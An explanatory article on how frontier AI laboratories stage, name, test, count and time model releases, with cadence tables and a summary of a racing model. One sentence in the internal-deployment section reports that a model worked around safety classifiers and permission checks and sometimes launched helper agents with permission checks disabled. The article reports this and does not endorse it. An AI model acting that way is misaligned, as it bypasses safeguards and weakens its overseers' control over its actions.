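# How frontier AI laboratories time, test and verify new model releases

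## What counts as a release, and the steps that lead to one

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest general capability of the day. Most of these are large language models, which take in text, and often images, produce text or computer code, and can use software tools to carry out long tasks. A release makes such a model available to people outside the company, whether a few partners or everyone. The definition needs to be this broad because laboratories now open a model in stages, to different people and with different restrictions, and because a new name does not always mean a new model.

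In late 2026 the strongest models open to the public came from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most work and the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest work. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 rank below them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began its current generation in September with the announcement *GPT-6 Astra* and has since followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's newest generation is Gemini 4, and its change log for developers lists the general release of the Argon version under October 13.

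### From a training run to a launch

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the training software feeds the model an enormous body of text cut into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more probable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models.

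Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. This includes fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and training it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

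Along the way the software saves the weights at intervals, and each saved state is a checkpoint. A tester who starts before training ends has to work on a checkpoint, which may differ from the version the public gets. Laboratories keep variants too. Anthropic describes a "helpful-only" version of its model without any safeguards, and it gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. (Anthropic's cards use "snapshot" for a checkpoint. Elsewhere, including in Anthropic's own developer documentation, a snapshot is a fixed version of a model already on offer.)

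Anthropic's 5.1 card gives no start or end date for either stage, but the company does publish cutoffs, which show roughly how recent the training data is. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's reference page for developers, lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, a little over four months after the end of January. For Fable 5.1, the knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and the card is dated September 1, at most about three months later. Any training that remained after the newest data was added, the final testing and the decision to launch all had to fit into those intervals. The cutoffs don't show how long training had already been running.

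Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, may begin long before release. It does not count as a release, but it can have practical effects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, during prerelease testing, the new models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Internal use can also reveal problems. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

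Pre-release testing covers all evaluation of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Anthropic ran most of the 5.1 tests itself and also considered outside evaluators' findings in its launch decision. A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework exists before the model does and applies to the next model as well. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the laboratory must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A system card reports how the laboratory tested a particular model and what it found.

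System cards change after launch, so it matters which version a reader has. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it on September 9, adding detail on the limits of its alignment tests. Anthropic revised its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 twice. According to the card's change log, the second revision, sixteen days after launch, corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low".

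### Kinds of release

The narrowest kind of release is limited access for chosen partners. From April 2026 Anthropic gave a model named Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. In June it launched Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) treats this as one model going from a handful of organisations to the public in under three months. That is a fair account of how fast Anthropic became willing to open a model of this class, but it is imprecise about the models, because the June card describes a new one and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Mythos 5 an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

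GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example of staged access because it involves a single named model offered to more users over time. OpenAI first offered it to a limited set of organisations through its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities were to remain restricted to a small group of trusted testers.

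A preview is something else, despite the name of Mythos Preview. Google uses the word for models that outside developers may already pay for and build products on, but with possibly tighter limits on use and as little as two weeks' notice before withdrawal. Previews in this sense are public. What they lack is a promise of permanence. (Google also has an "experimental" class, with still fewer promises, for gathering feedback.)

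General availability (GA) is the stage at which a laboratory offers a model to its ordinary customers as a finished product. Google put Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into preview on March 3, 2026 and made it generally available on May 7, about nine weeks later. Some models never reach this stage. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, then its most capable model, as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down in March 2026. Counting only generally available models as releases would exclude it, although developers had used it for almost four months.

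A "general" release also has limits. Fable 5.2 is available to subscribers on five of Anthropic's plans and to developers through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. Its safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

In all these cases the weights stay on computers that the laboratory or its cloud partners control, and users only send requests. If a laboratory publishes the weights, as Google did with its Gemma 4 family in April 2026, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The laboratory can later stop distributing the weights, but it cannot delete other people's copies, even if a government orders it to. It can, however, switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 some time after the June launch, before later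 restoring access. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the shutdown to a set of government directives.

### Names that stay put and names that move

Developers choose a model by putting its name in each request. Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs to know whether that name always leads to the same model.

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a released model. An alias is a name that the laboratory can reassign from one version to another. Google offers aliases ending in "latest" and reassigns them with every new release, normally after two weeks' notice by email. In January 2026, gemini-flash-latest pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and from May 19 it pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

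Before the Claude 4.6 generation, the full name of an Anthropic model included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated version. From 4.6 onwards, Anthropic dropped the dates, and the short name refers to one fixed snapshot. The names claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6 therefore look alike, but only the first can be switched to a different snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* treats this as a common confusion.

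Requests made under a stable model name can later be sent to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, under a name that by Google's own definition should point to one specific model. On October 8, Google deprecated it and began automatically routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who reran a test under the old name in mid-October was testing the newer model, perhaps without noticing. Google's cloud platform, by contrast, typically returns an error when someone requests a retired model, which is inconvenient for customers but much safer for measurement.

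A true snapshot fixes the weights but not everything a user sees. Anthropic warns that the software around the weights can change, including the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the router that decides where a request goes. In an early case, two days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic recorded a change to the safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models. The new safeguard passed flagged requests to an Opus model, but Fable 5 kept its name.

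The last step is retirement. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice and says in *Model deprecations* that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Claude Opus 4.1, whose snapshot is dated August 5, 2025, went out of service exactly a year later. Fable 5.2 is guaranteed to remain available until at least November 9, 2027. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models available again at some point, but it concedes that researchers meanwhile lose models they need for comparison. Outsiders may then be unable to check a disputed claim about an old model.

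### New base model or point release

A laboratory can produce its next model by pretraining a new base model from scratch or by giving an existing base model more or better post-training. The second kind is usually called a point release, after the digit that follows the decimal point in the version number. A point release takes much less work, so a run of quick point releases is weaker evidence of fast underlying progress than a run of new base models would be.

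The version number doesn't show which kind of release a model is, because laboratories number their models as they please. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 a configuration of "a new large language model", even though it is numbered like a point release of Fable 5. Its knowledge cutoff is five months later than Fable 5's, so it at least went through further training on newer data. For 5.2, Anthropic writes that it has "upgraded" Fable and Mythos, and the cutoff is again June 2026. This is consistent with 5.1 and 5.2 sharing a base model, but the common cutoff doesn't prove it, since Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same one. Without inside information, the safest description of 5.2 is a new version whose base model is unknown.

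### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: one release or two?

In a single announcement on November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through verification programmes for security work or the life sciences.

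Someone tracking how fast AI abilities advance should count Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one release, because they perform almost identically when the safeguards don't intervene. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card at length, also treats them as one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses "Mythos" for both by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters.

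A model launched in two versions counts as two releases if the question is what people outside the lab can now do with it. The clearest example is the June pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers caught cybersecurity requests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8 so reliably that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Its launch therefore gave the public almost no new hacking capability. Mythos 5 scored far higher, so the vetted partners who received it got a much stronger model for this work than the public did, though it scored only modestly above Mythos Preview.

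A laboratory can measure the abilities of the shared weights once, but it has to test each set of safeguards separately, so Anthropic states for every section of the 5.1 card which configuration it evaluated. Configurations of the same model can also become available on different dates. When Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, vetted life scientists could apply for relaxed safeguards, while the equivalent for security teams was still to come "in the near future".

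Anyone counting releases therefore has to say whether they are counting sets of weights, product names, or occasions when a new group of people gained access. For example, Anthropic launched versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of this pair between June 9 and November 9, 2026, which is three releases if counted by weights and six if counted by name.

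## How often the laboratories release models

Release cadence can mean either the interval between one laboratory's releases or the interval between successive releases from any laboratory. The industry-wide interval is always shorter, and it can shrink even if no single laboratory speeds up.

If five laboratories each release a model every 60 days, the industry averages one release every 12 days. If five more laboratories join at the same pace, the average interval falls to 6 days, even though no laboratory is releasing models more often. More generally, a laboratory that releases a model every T days contributes 1/T releases per day, and the industry's mean interval is 1 divided by the sum of these rates.

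Model releases come in bunches. On September 21, 2026, xAI released Grok 4.7. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sonnet 5.5 followed on September 28 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. This bunching tends to make the median gap between releases (the middle value when the gaps are in order of size) shorter than the mean gap. If releases fell at random, the median would be about 0.69 times the mean, so a 12-day mean would mean a median of about 8 days. Readers therefore can't compare one study's median with another study's mean.

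In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) measured the gaps between flagship model releases, both across the industry and within individual laboratories. The data covers 67 releases between March 2023 and mid-July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and two Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Across the industry, the mean gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto attributes much of this decline to more laboratories entering the field, but individual laboratories also released models more often. Anthropic's mean gap was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35.

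Part of the recent speed-up came when laboratories stopped saving their improvements for a yearly flagship and began to sell them as point releases. They can make that change only once, a reason Segreto also gives, so it would be a poor forecast to assume that the industry gap will keep halving every year. At that rate, there would be a flagship release every day by about 2029.

### Why the published counts disagree

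Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) reports 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. Segreto counts only 24 for 2025, mostly because the two sources include different things. Keenable covers ten laboratories and counts public language models of every size, but excludes fine-tuned variants and models for images, audio or video. Segreto covers seven laboratories, counts only flagships and treats a family launched on one day as a single release. Segreto also leaves out the French company Mistral, which accounts for 32 of the 223 releases in Keenable's full list, more than Anthropic or Google. Keenable's software compiled the report automatically from a public tracker, and the company doesn't vouch for its contents, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact totals. Both sources show steep growth between 2023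 and 2025, with releases quadrupling in Keenable's count and tripling in Segreto's.

Broader counting rules produce much larger numbers. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026) counts 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days, from eight models launched on five days. It counts each model four times because the standard and "Pro" versions each have a second entry for requests submitted in batches.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick. He had argued that if AI can help improve AI, even weakly, the laboratories that manage it should release models faster and faster, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts counted new flagships and major versions since early 2023 and found 13 for Anthropic (6 of them in the four quarters to June 2026), 11 for OpenAI (5), 8 for Google (4), 7 for Meta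 (0) and 5 for DeepSeek (2). It concluded that, of the five, only Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating.

With counts this small, one or two borderline decisions can bend a line, and the rule leaves plenty of room for them. It excludes point releases, yet the models it accepts include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The zero for Meta is also doubtful. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and Muse Spark scores higher than DeepSeek's V4, which SwiftAlerts does count, on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. (Segreto misses Muse Spark too.)

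Later releases made the conclusion out of date. Google released four large or mid-sized models in the twelve weeks from July 21, after only two in the first half of the year. Meta released four between July 9 and October 12. xAI, which SwiftAlerts didn't cover, released three between July 8 and September 21. SwiftAlerts had warned that AI-driven research could explain a faster cadence, but that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could explain it equally well. Cadence looks like even weaker evidence of the self-improvement loop now that laboratories supposedly without it have released models this quickly.

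Release dates can be ambiguous or wrongly recorded. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but outsiders could not use it until April 16, 2025, and Epoch AI records both dates. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, 2026, but developers could not use it through the API until February 24. LMMarketCap lists Muse Spark 1.1 a week later than Epoch AI does. When DemandSphere (2026) audited its own tracker of about 42 models, it corrected six release dates.

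### Main releases since early 2025

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google's change log where these cover the launch. Most of the other dates come from Epoch AI and LMMarketCap. A launch counts if a laboratory offered the public a large or mid-sized language model under a new name, and models launched on the same day count as one launch.

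The rule excludes small versions (mini, nano, Haiku, Flash-Lite), OpenAI's "Pro" versions (which use more computing power on the same model), and separate open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also excludes updates that keep the old name, and specialised models unless they were the first to carry their version number. Claude Mythos Preview is excluded because its release was limited.

| Laboratory | 2025 | 2026 | Median interval |
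|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6 Sol (Sep 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 29), GPT-6.1 Terra (Oct 26) | 46 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 17), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Sonnet 5 (Jun 30), Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sep 28), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | 42 days |
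| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), 2.5 Pro (Mar 31), 2.5 Flash (Apr 17), 3 Pro (Nov 18), 3 Flash (Dec 17) | 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), 3.5 Flash (May 19), 3.6 Flash (Jul 21), 3.7 Flash (Aug 13), 3.8 Flash (Sep 2), 4 Argon (Oct 13) | 47.5 days |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Apr 9), 4 (Jul 9), 4 Fast (Sep 19) | 4.20 (Feb 17), 4.3 (Apr 17), 4.5 (Jul 8), 4.6 (Aug 12), 4.7 (Sep 21) | 72 days |
| Meta | Llama 4 (Apr 5) | Muse Spark (Apr 8), 1.1 (Jul 9), 1.2 (Aug 5), 1.3 (Sep 2), Muse Wonder (Oct 12) | 40 days |
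| DeepSeek | R1 (Jan 20), V3.1 (Aug 21), V3.2 (Sep 29) | V4 (Apr 24), V4.1 Flash (Sep 10) | 173 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (Jul 12), K2 Thinking (Nov 6) | K2.5 (Jan 27), K2.6 (Apr 20), K2.7 Code (Jun 12), K3 (Jul 16), K3.1 Pro (Oct 23) | 82.5 days |

The table omits GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI's changelog did not yet list it on November 5. Adding it would lower OpenAI's median somewhat. The rows for the last four laboratories may be missing a launch or two because Epoch AI covers only models it has scored.

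The seven laboratories together launched a model about every ten days between January 2025 and November 2026, although no single laboratory had a median gap between launches of less than 40 days. They launched 25 models in 2025 and 42 so far in 2026. Most of the laboratories sped up, and newcomers can't explain the rise because the list of laboratories is the same in both years.

Some of the medians are sensitive to a single release or date. Meta's median is 40 days even though more than a year passed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and it would be 60 days without Muse Wonder. In another dataset, Epoch AI dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to April 9, 2025, and using that date would change Google's median to 52 days.

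DeepSeek often improves a model without changing its name, as it did with R1 in May 2025 and V4 Pro in August 2026. If these updates are excluded, the company looks very slow, with a median of 173 days between releases. Counting them lowers the median to 63 days, which is close to xAI's pace.

Anthropic's row shows that many of the extra launches come from cheaper models. All five of its launches in 2025 brought a new top model, but only six of its eleven in 2026 did. The other five were cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. Counting top models alone, Anthropic's median interval is 69.5 days. It replaced its best public model about as often in 2026 as in 2025, but it now updates models at several price levels on separate dates.

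The table also leaves out withdrawals, such as Fable 5's suspension from June 12, three days after its launch, to July 1.

### Whether more releases mean faster progress

Progress over a year equals the number of releases multiplied by the average improvement per release. A laboratory that improves its best model by 14 points on some scale in a year can release the gain in two steps of 7 points or six steps of about 2.3. Customers get some of the improvement earlier with six steps, but they have the same model by the end of the year.

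Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number, have recently risen by 14 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's table of scores also shows which models beat every earlier one, and the number of these can be compared with the number of releases.

| Year | Models of all sizes (Keenable) | Flagships (Segreto) | New top scores (from Epoch AI's data) | Rise in the top score |
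|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55 | 12 | 6 | 16.5 points |
| 2025 | 84 | 24 | 7 | 12.4 points |
| 2026 | 55 (to July 31) | 23 (to July 16) | 4 (to August 13) | 7.4 points |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of releases rose by half on one count and doubled on the other. The number of new top scores on the index rose from six to seven, and the top score gained fewer points in 2025 than in 2024. The 2024 gain was unusually large because OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, early reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, added almost 13 points in the second half of that year. Even allowing for this, neither the number of new top scores nor the yearly gain came close to doubling.

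Progress did speed up earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year from September 2024, once reasoning models had arrived. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024. It also noted a similar acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon, the research group METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. Since September 2024 a straight line has fit the top scores well, while the number of releases has kept growing. The line is fitted to only 13 models, so a mild acceleration could go undetected, but one as steep as the growth in releases would probably show.

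Segreto sensibly proposes that capability is compounding only if the gaps between releases shrink while the improvement per release holds steady. On Epoch AI's index, that improvement has not held steady. Dividing each year's rise in the top score by Segreto's number of flagships gives about 1.4 points per release in 2024, 0.5 in 2025 and 0.3 in the first part of 2026. This is a crude measure, since many of the flagships came from laboratories catching up with the leader. Segreto would prefer to measure the length of task a model can complete, which doubles about every seven months according to *The Release Clock*. A steady doubling time means exponential growth, but the growth doesn't speed up when laboratories release more often.

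Releases that set a new top score are a better guide to the frontier than releases in general. GPT-4 kept the top score for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for a third as long. From March 2025 to June 2026, the median gap between new leaders was 48 days, with no clear trend towards shorter gaps.

These counts have weaknesses too. Some records were set by tiny margins. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Fable 5 holds the record in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but trails it by 0.3 points in another Epoch AI table. The choice of index matters even more, because it can make the lead appear to change hands ever faster. Keenable uses a different index, on which the average gap between the last five leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the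 end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the last five gaps at the end of 2025 averaged 48 days.

Laboratories can release many models without raising the top score, and the clearest example is the nine weeks after Fable 5. By August 13, Epoch AI had scored 20 models released after it, and none had beaten it. Many of them were still useful. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Moonshot's K3 scored higher than GPT-5.4, a leading model only four months older. Releases like these can lower the price of a given ability or increase the number of companies that supply it, and neither change appears in a chart of top scores.

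Google's Flash models show that equal steps in version number can bring unequal changes in performance. According to tbreak (2026), Google called Gemini 3.8 Flash its third Flash release in six weeks. Google had presented the first, 3.6 Flash, as cheaper and less wordy, with better coding and planning, but it scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than 3.5 Flash had in May. Three weeks later, 3.7 Flash added 3 points.

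OpenAI, by contrast, launched no main model between GPT-5.6 on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, while the other laboratories in the table launched nine. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI reported new best results in software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

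## What sets the date: competition, compute and commerce

Four companies released models in the busiest week of 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI ended a quiet summer with GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Competition affects release dates, but the close timing doesn't prove that the companies were racing each other to the day. A laboratory can only choose a date once it has a model worth releasing and enough chips to run it.

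### The argument from competition

The argument that competition brings releases forward assumes that customers go to the laboratory with the best model, that laboratories anticipate when their rivals will launch, and that a laboratory can move its own date, for example by cutting back on refinement or testing. Anticipation is the least essential assumption, since a laboratory can also react after a rival launches.

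Being ahead matters to some customers. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in market share among business customers by some measures, helped by Claude's popularity for coding. But the effect can be smaller than the laboratories fear. Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped the leaderboards in November 2025, but it hurt ChatGPT less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. By October 2026, The Information was reporting the trend under the headline *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*.

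Price is a likely reason for the timing. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) describes price as a main selling point of the late September launches, and reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less than Opus 5 and matches Fable 5.1 on most work. A laboratory may therefore rush to release a model that is cheaper than a rival's, even if it isn't better.

There is less evidence that laboratories plan around each other's dates. In December 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. The text survives in a copy, techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*. The report describes OpenAI's general behavior. For most launches that fall on the same day, the only evidence of a connection is the shared date.

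OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both became available on July 9, 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. But The Information reported that OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request. OpenAI therefore wasn't free to pick its public release date. On September 22, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna launched, all at lower cost (Schoon, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today*). OpenAI was holding its DevDay conference the following week, so it had a reason to launch in late September whatever Anthropic did.

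By the counting rule of the table of main releases above, the seven laboratories launched 42 models between January 1 and November 9, 2026, all on weekdays. Those launches form 732 pairs of models from different laboratories, and the period has 223 weekdays. By a rough calculation, if the laboratories picked weekdays at random, about 3.3 of these pairs (732/223) would share a date. Five did, on February 5, February 17, July 9, September 2 and September 22. Chance alone would produce five or more about a quarter of the time.

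September as a whole is harder to attribute to chance, because it had ten of the 42 launches and an even spread would give it four. A shared calendar could produce this cluster without laboratories reacting to each other. Altman told CNBC that all the laboratories were iterating faster, and that part of the reason for the recent burst was that people were back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Chinese laboratories cluster their launches too. Four of them released flagships in the week before the Lunar New Year, by the count in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026).

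### What the "code red" changed

The best-documented case of a rival influencing a release date is GPT-5.2. On December 1, 2025, less than two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and delayed projects such as AI agents and advertising. According to Sun (2025), The Verge reported on December 5 that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9. OpenAI released it on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

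OpenAI denied that it had rushed. Kahn reports that Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't why it came out that week. Business customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so some version of it existed before the memo. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives say that they had been working on GPT-5.2 for "many months" and that it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3.

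The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to deny rushing, since it faced several lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. But even if The Verge was right, OpenAI moved the release forward by less than three weeks, because it had already planned it for December. Pressure from Google could explain why GPT-5.2 came out on December 11 instead of later that month, but not why OpenAI had a new model nearly ready four weeks after the last one.

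A laboratory can release models more often by running more projects at once, which takes money and people but doesn't require cutting back on testing. Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on "multiple iterations of models at a time". If a model takes six months to build and a laboratory has six under way, evenly staggered, it can launch one every month.

### Racing in theory, and reasons to wait

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) mathematically models the trade-off between speed and caution in a race to build AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its s is the probability that the winning AI is safe. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e (where e is enmity), and a disaster at 0.

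Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore does better by overtaking if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, this maximum is 0.4, and halving the lead halves it.

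The model covers a single race that only one team can win. A laboratory that loses the lead in September can regain it in November, so it loses much less by waiting a week for more tests than a team in the model would. The model's numbers therefore don't apply to product launches, but laboratories might still be most tempted to cut testing when the race is closest.

Competition can also make a laboratory wait. If rivals have just released a better model, launching a weaker one attracts few customers and is somewhat embarrassing. Google and Meta both held models back in 2026 when their rivals were ahead.

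At its developer conference in May, Google said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out the next month. In June it moved the launch to July to collect more feedback from early testers, according to a Business Insider story relayed by IT之家 in *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). The model had still not been released by July 16, according to *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026). People inside Google had told Bloomberg that the company was trying to improve the model, above all at coding.

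凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's account. Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Google also has to satisfy many internal stakeholders and fit each model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube, which can slow a launch. A Google spokesperson didn't confirm any of these causes, but said that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and talking to the US government about testing.

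Gemini 3.5 Pro is not among the main releases up to early November. Google's next model outside its Flash line was Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13. Google released three Flash models in the meantime, so its release cadence alone suggested it was speeding up, even though its top model was months late.

Meta postponed the release of a model codenamed Avocado from mid-March 2026 to May at the earliest. In internal tests, Avocado trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarises in *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini for a while. A Reuters source placed Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Asked about the delay, a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the next model would be good but would above all "show the rapid trajectory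 we're on", American Bazaar reports.

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, less than four weeks after these stories. If Muse Spark was the public name for Avocado, the delay was much shorter than the sources had predicted. News reports of a postponement are much better evidence of a delay than of its length.

### How long training takes

Pretraining time depends on how much arithmetic the model needs and how fast the chips do it:

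T = C / (N × P × U)

C is the total number of operations (additions and multiplications), N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice. Take a run of 5×10^26 operations on 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation:

T = 5×10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

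Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and because hardware fails. At 30% utilisation, the same run takes 193 days. SwiftAlerts cites a program called FlashAttention-4 that reached 71% on Nvidia's B200 chip in March 2026. The program speeds up only one part of the calculation, but if the whole run reached 71%, training would take 82 days. Doubling the number of chips halves the time only if utilisation stays the same, which gets harder as more chips exchange data.

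At 145 days per run, this cluster could pretrain two and a half models a year. Anthropic launched eleven models between February and November 2026. A laboratory with only one such cluster couldn't pretrain a new base model of this size for every launch at that rate, so most of its launches would have to be smaller models or existing base models with further post-training.

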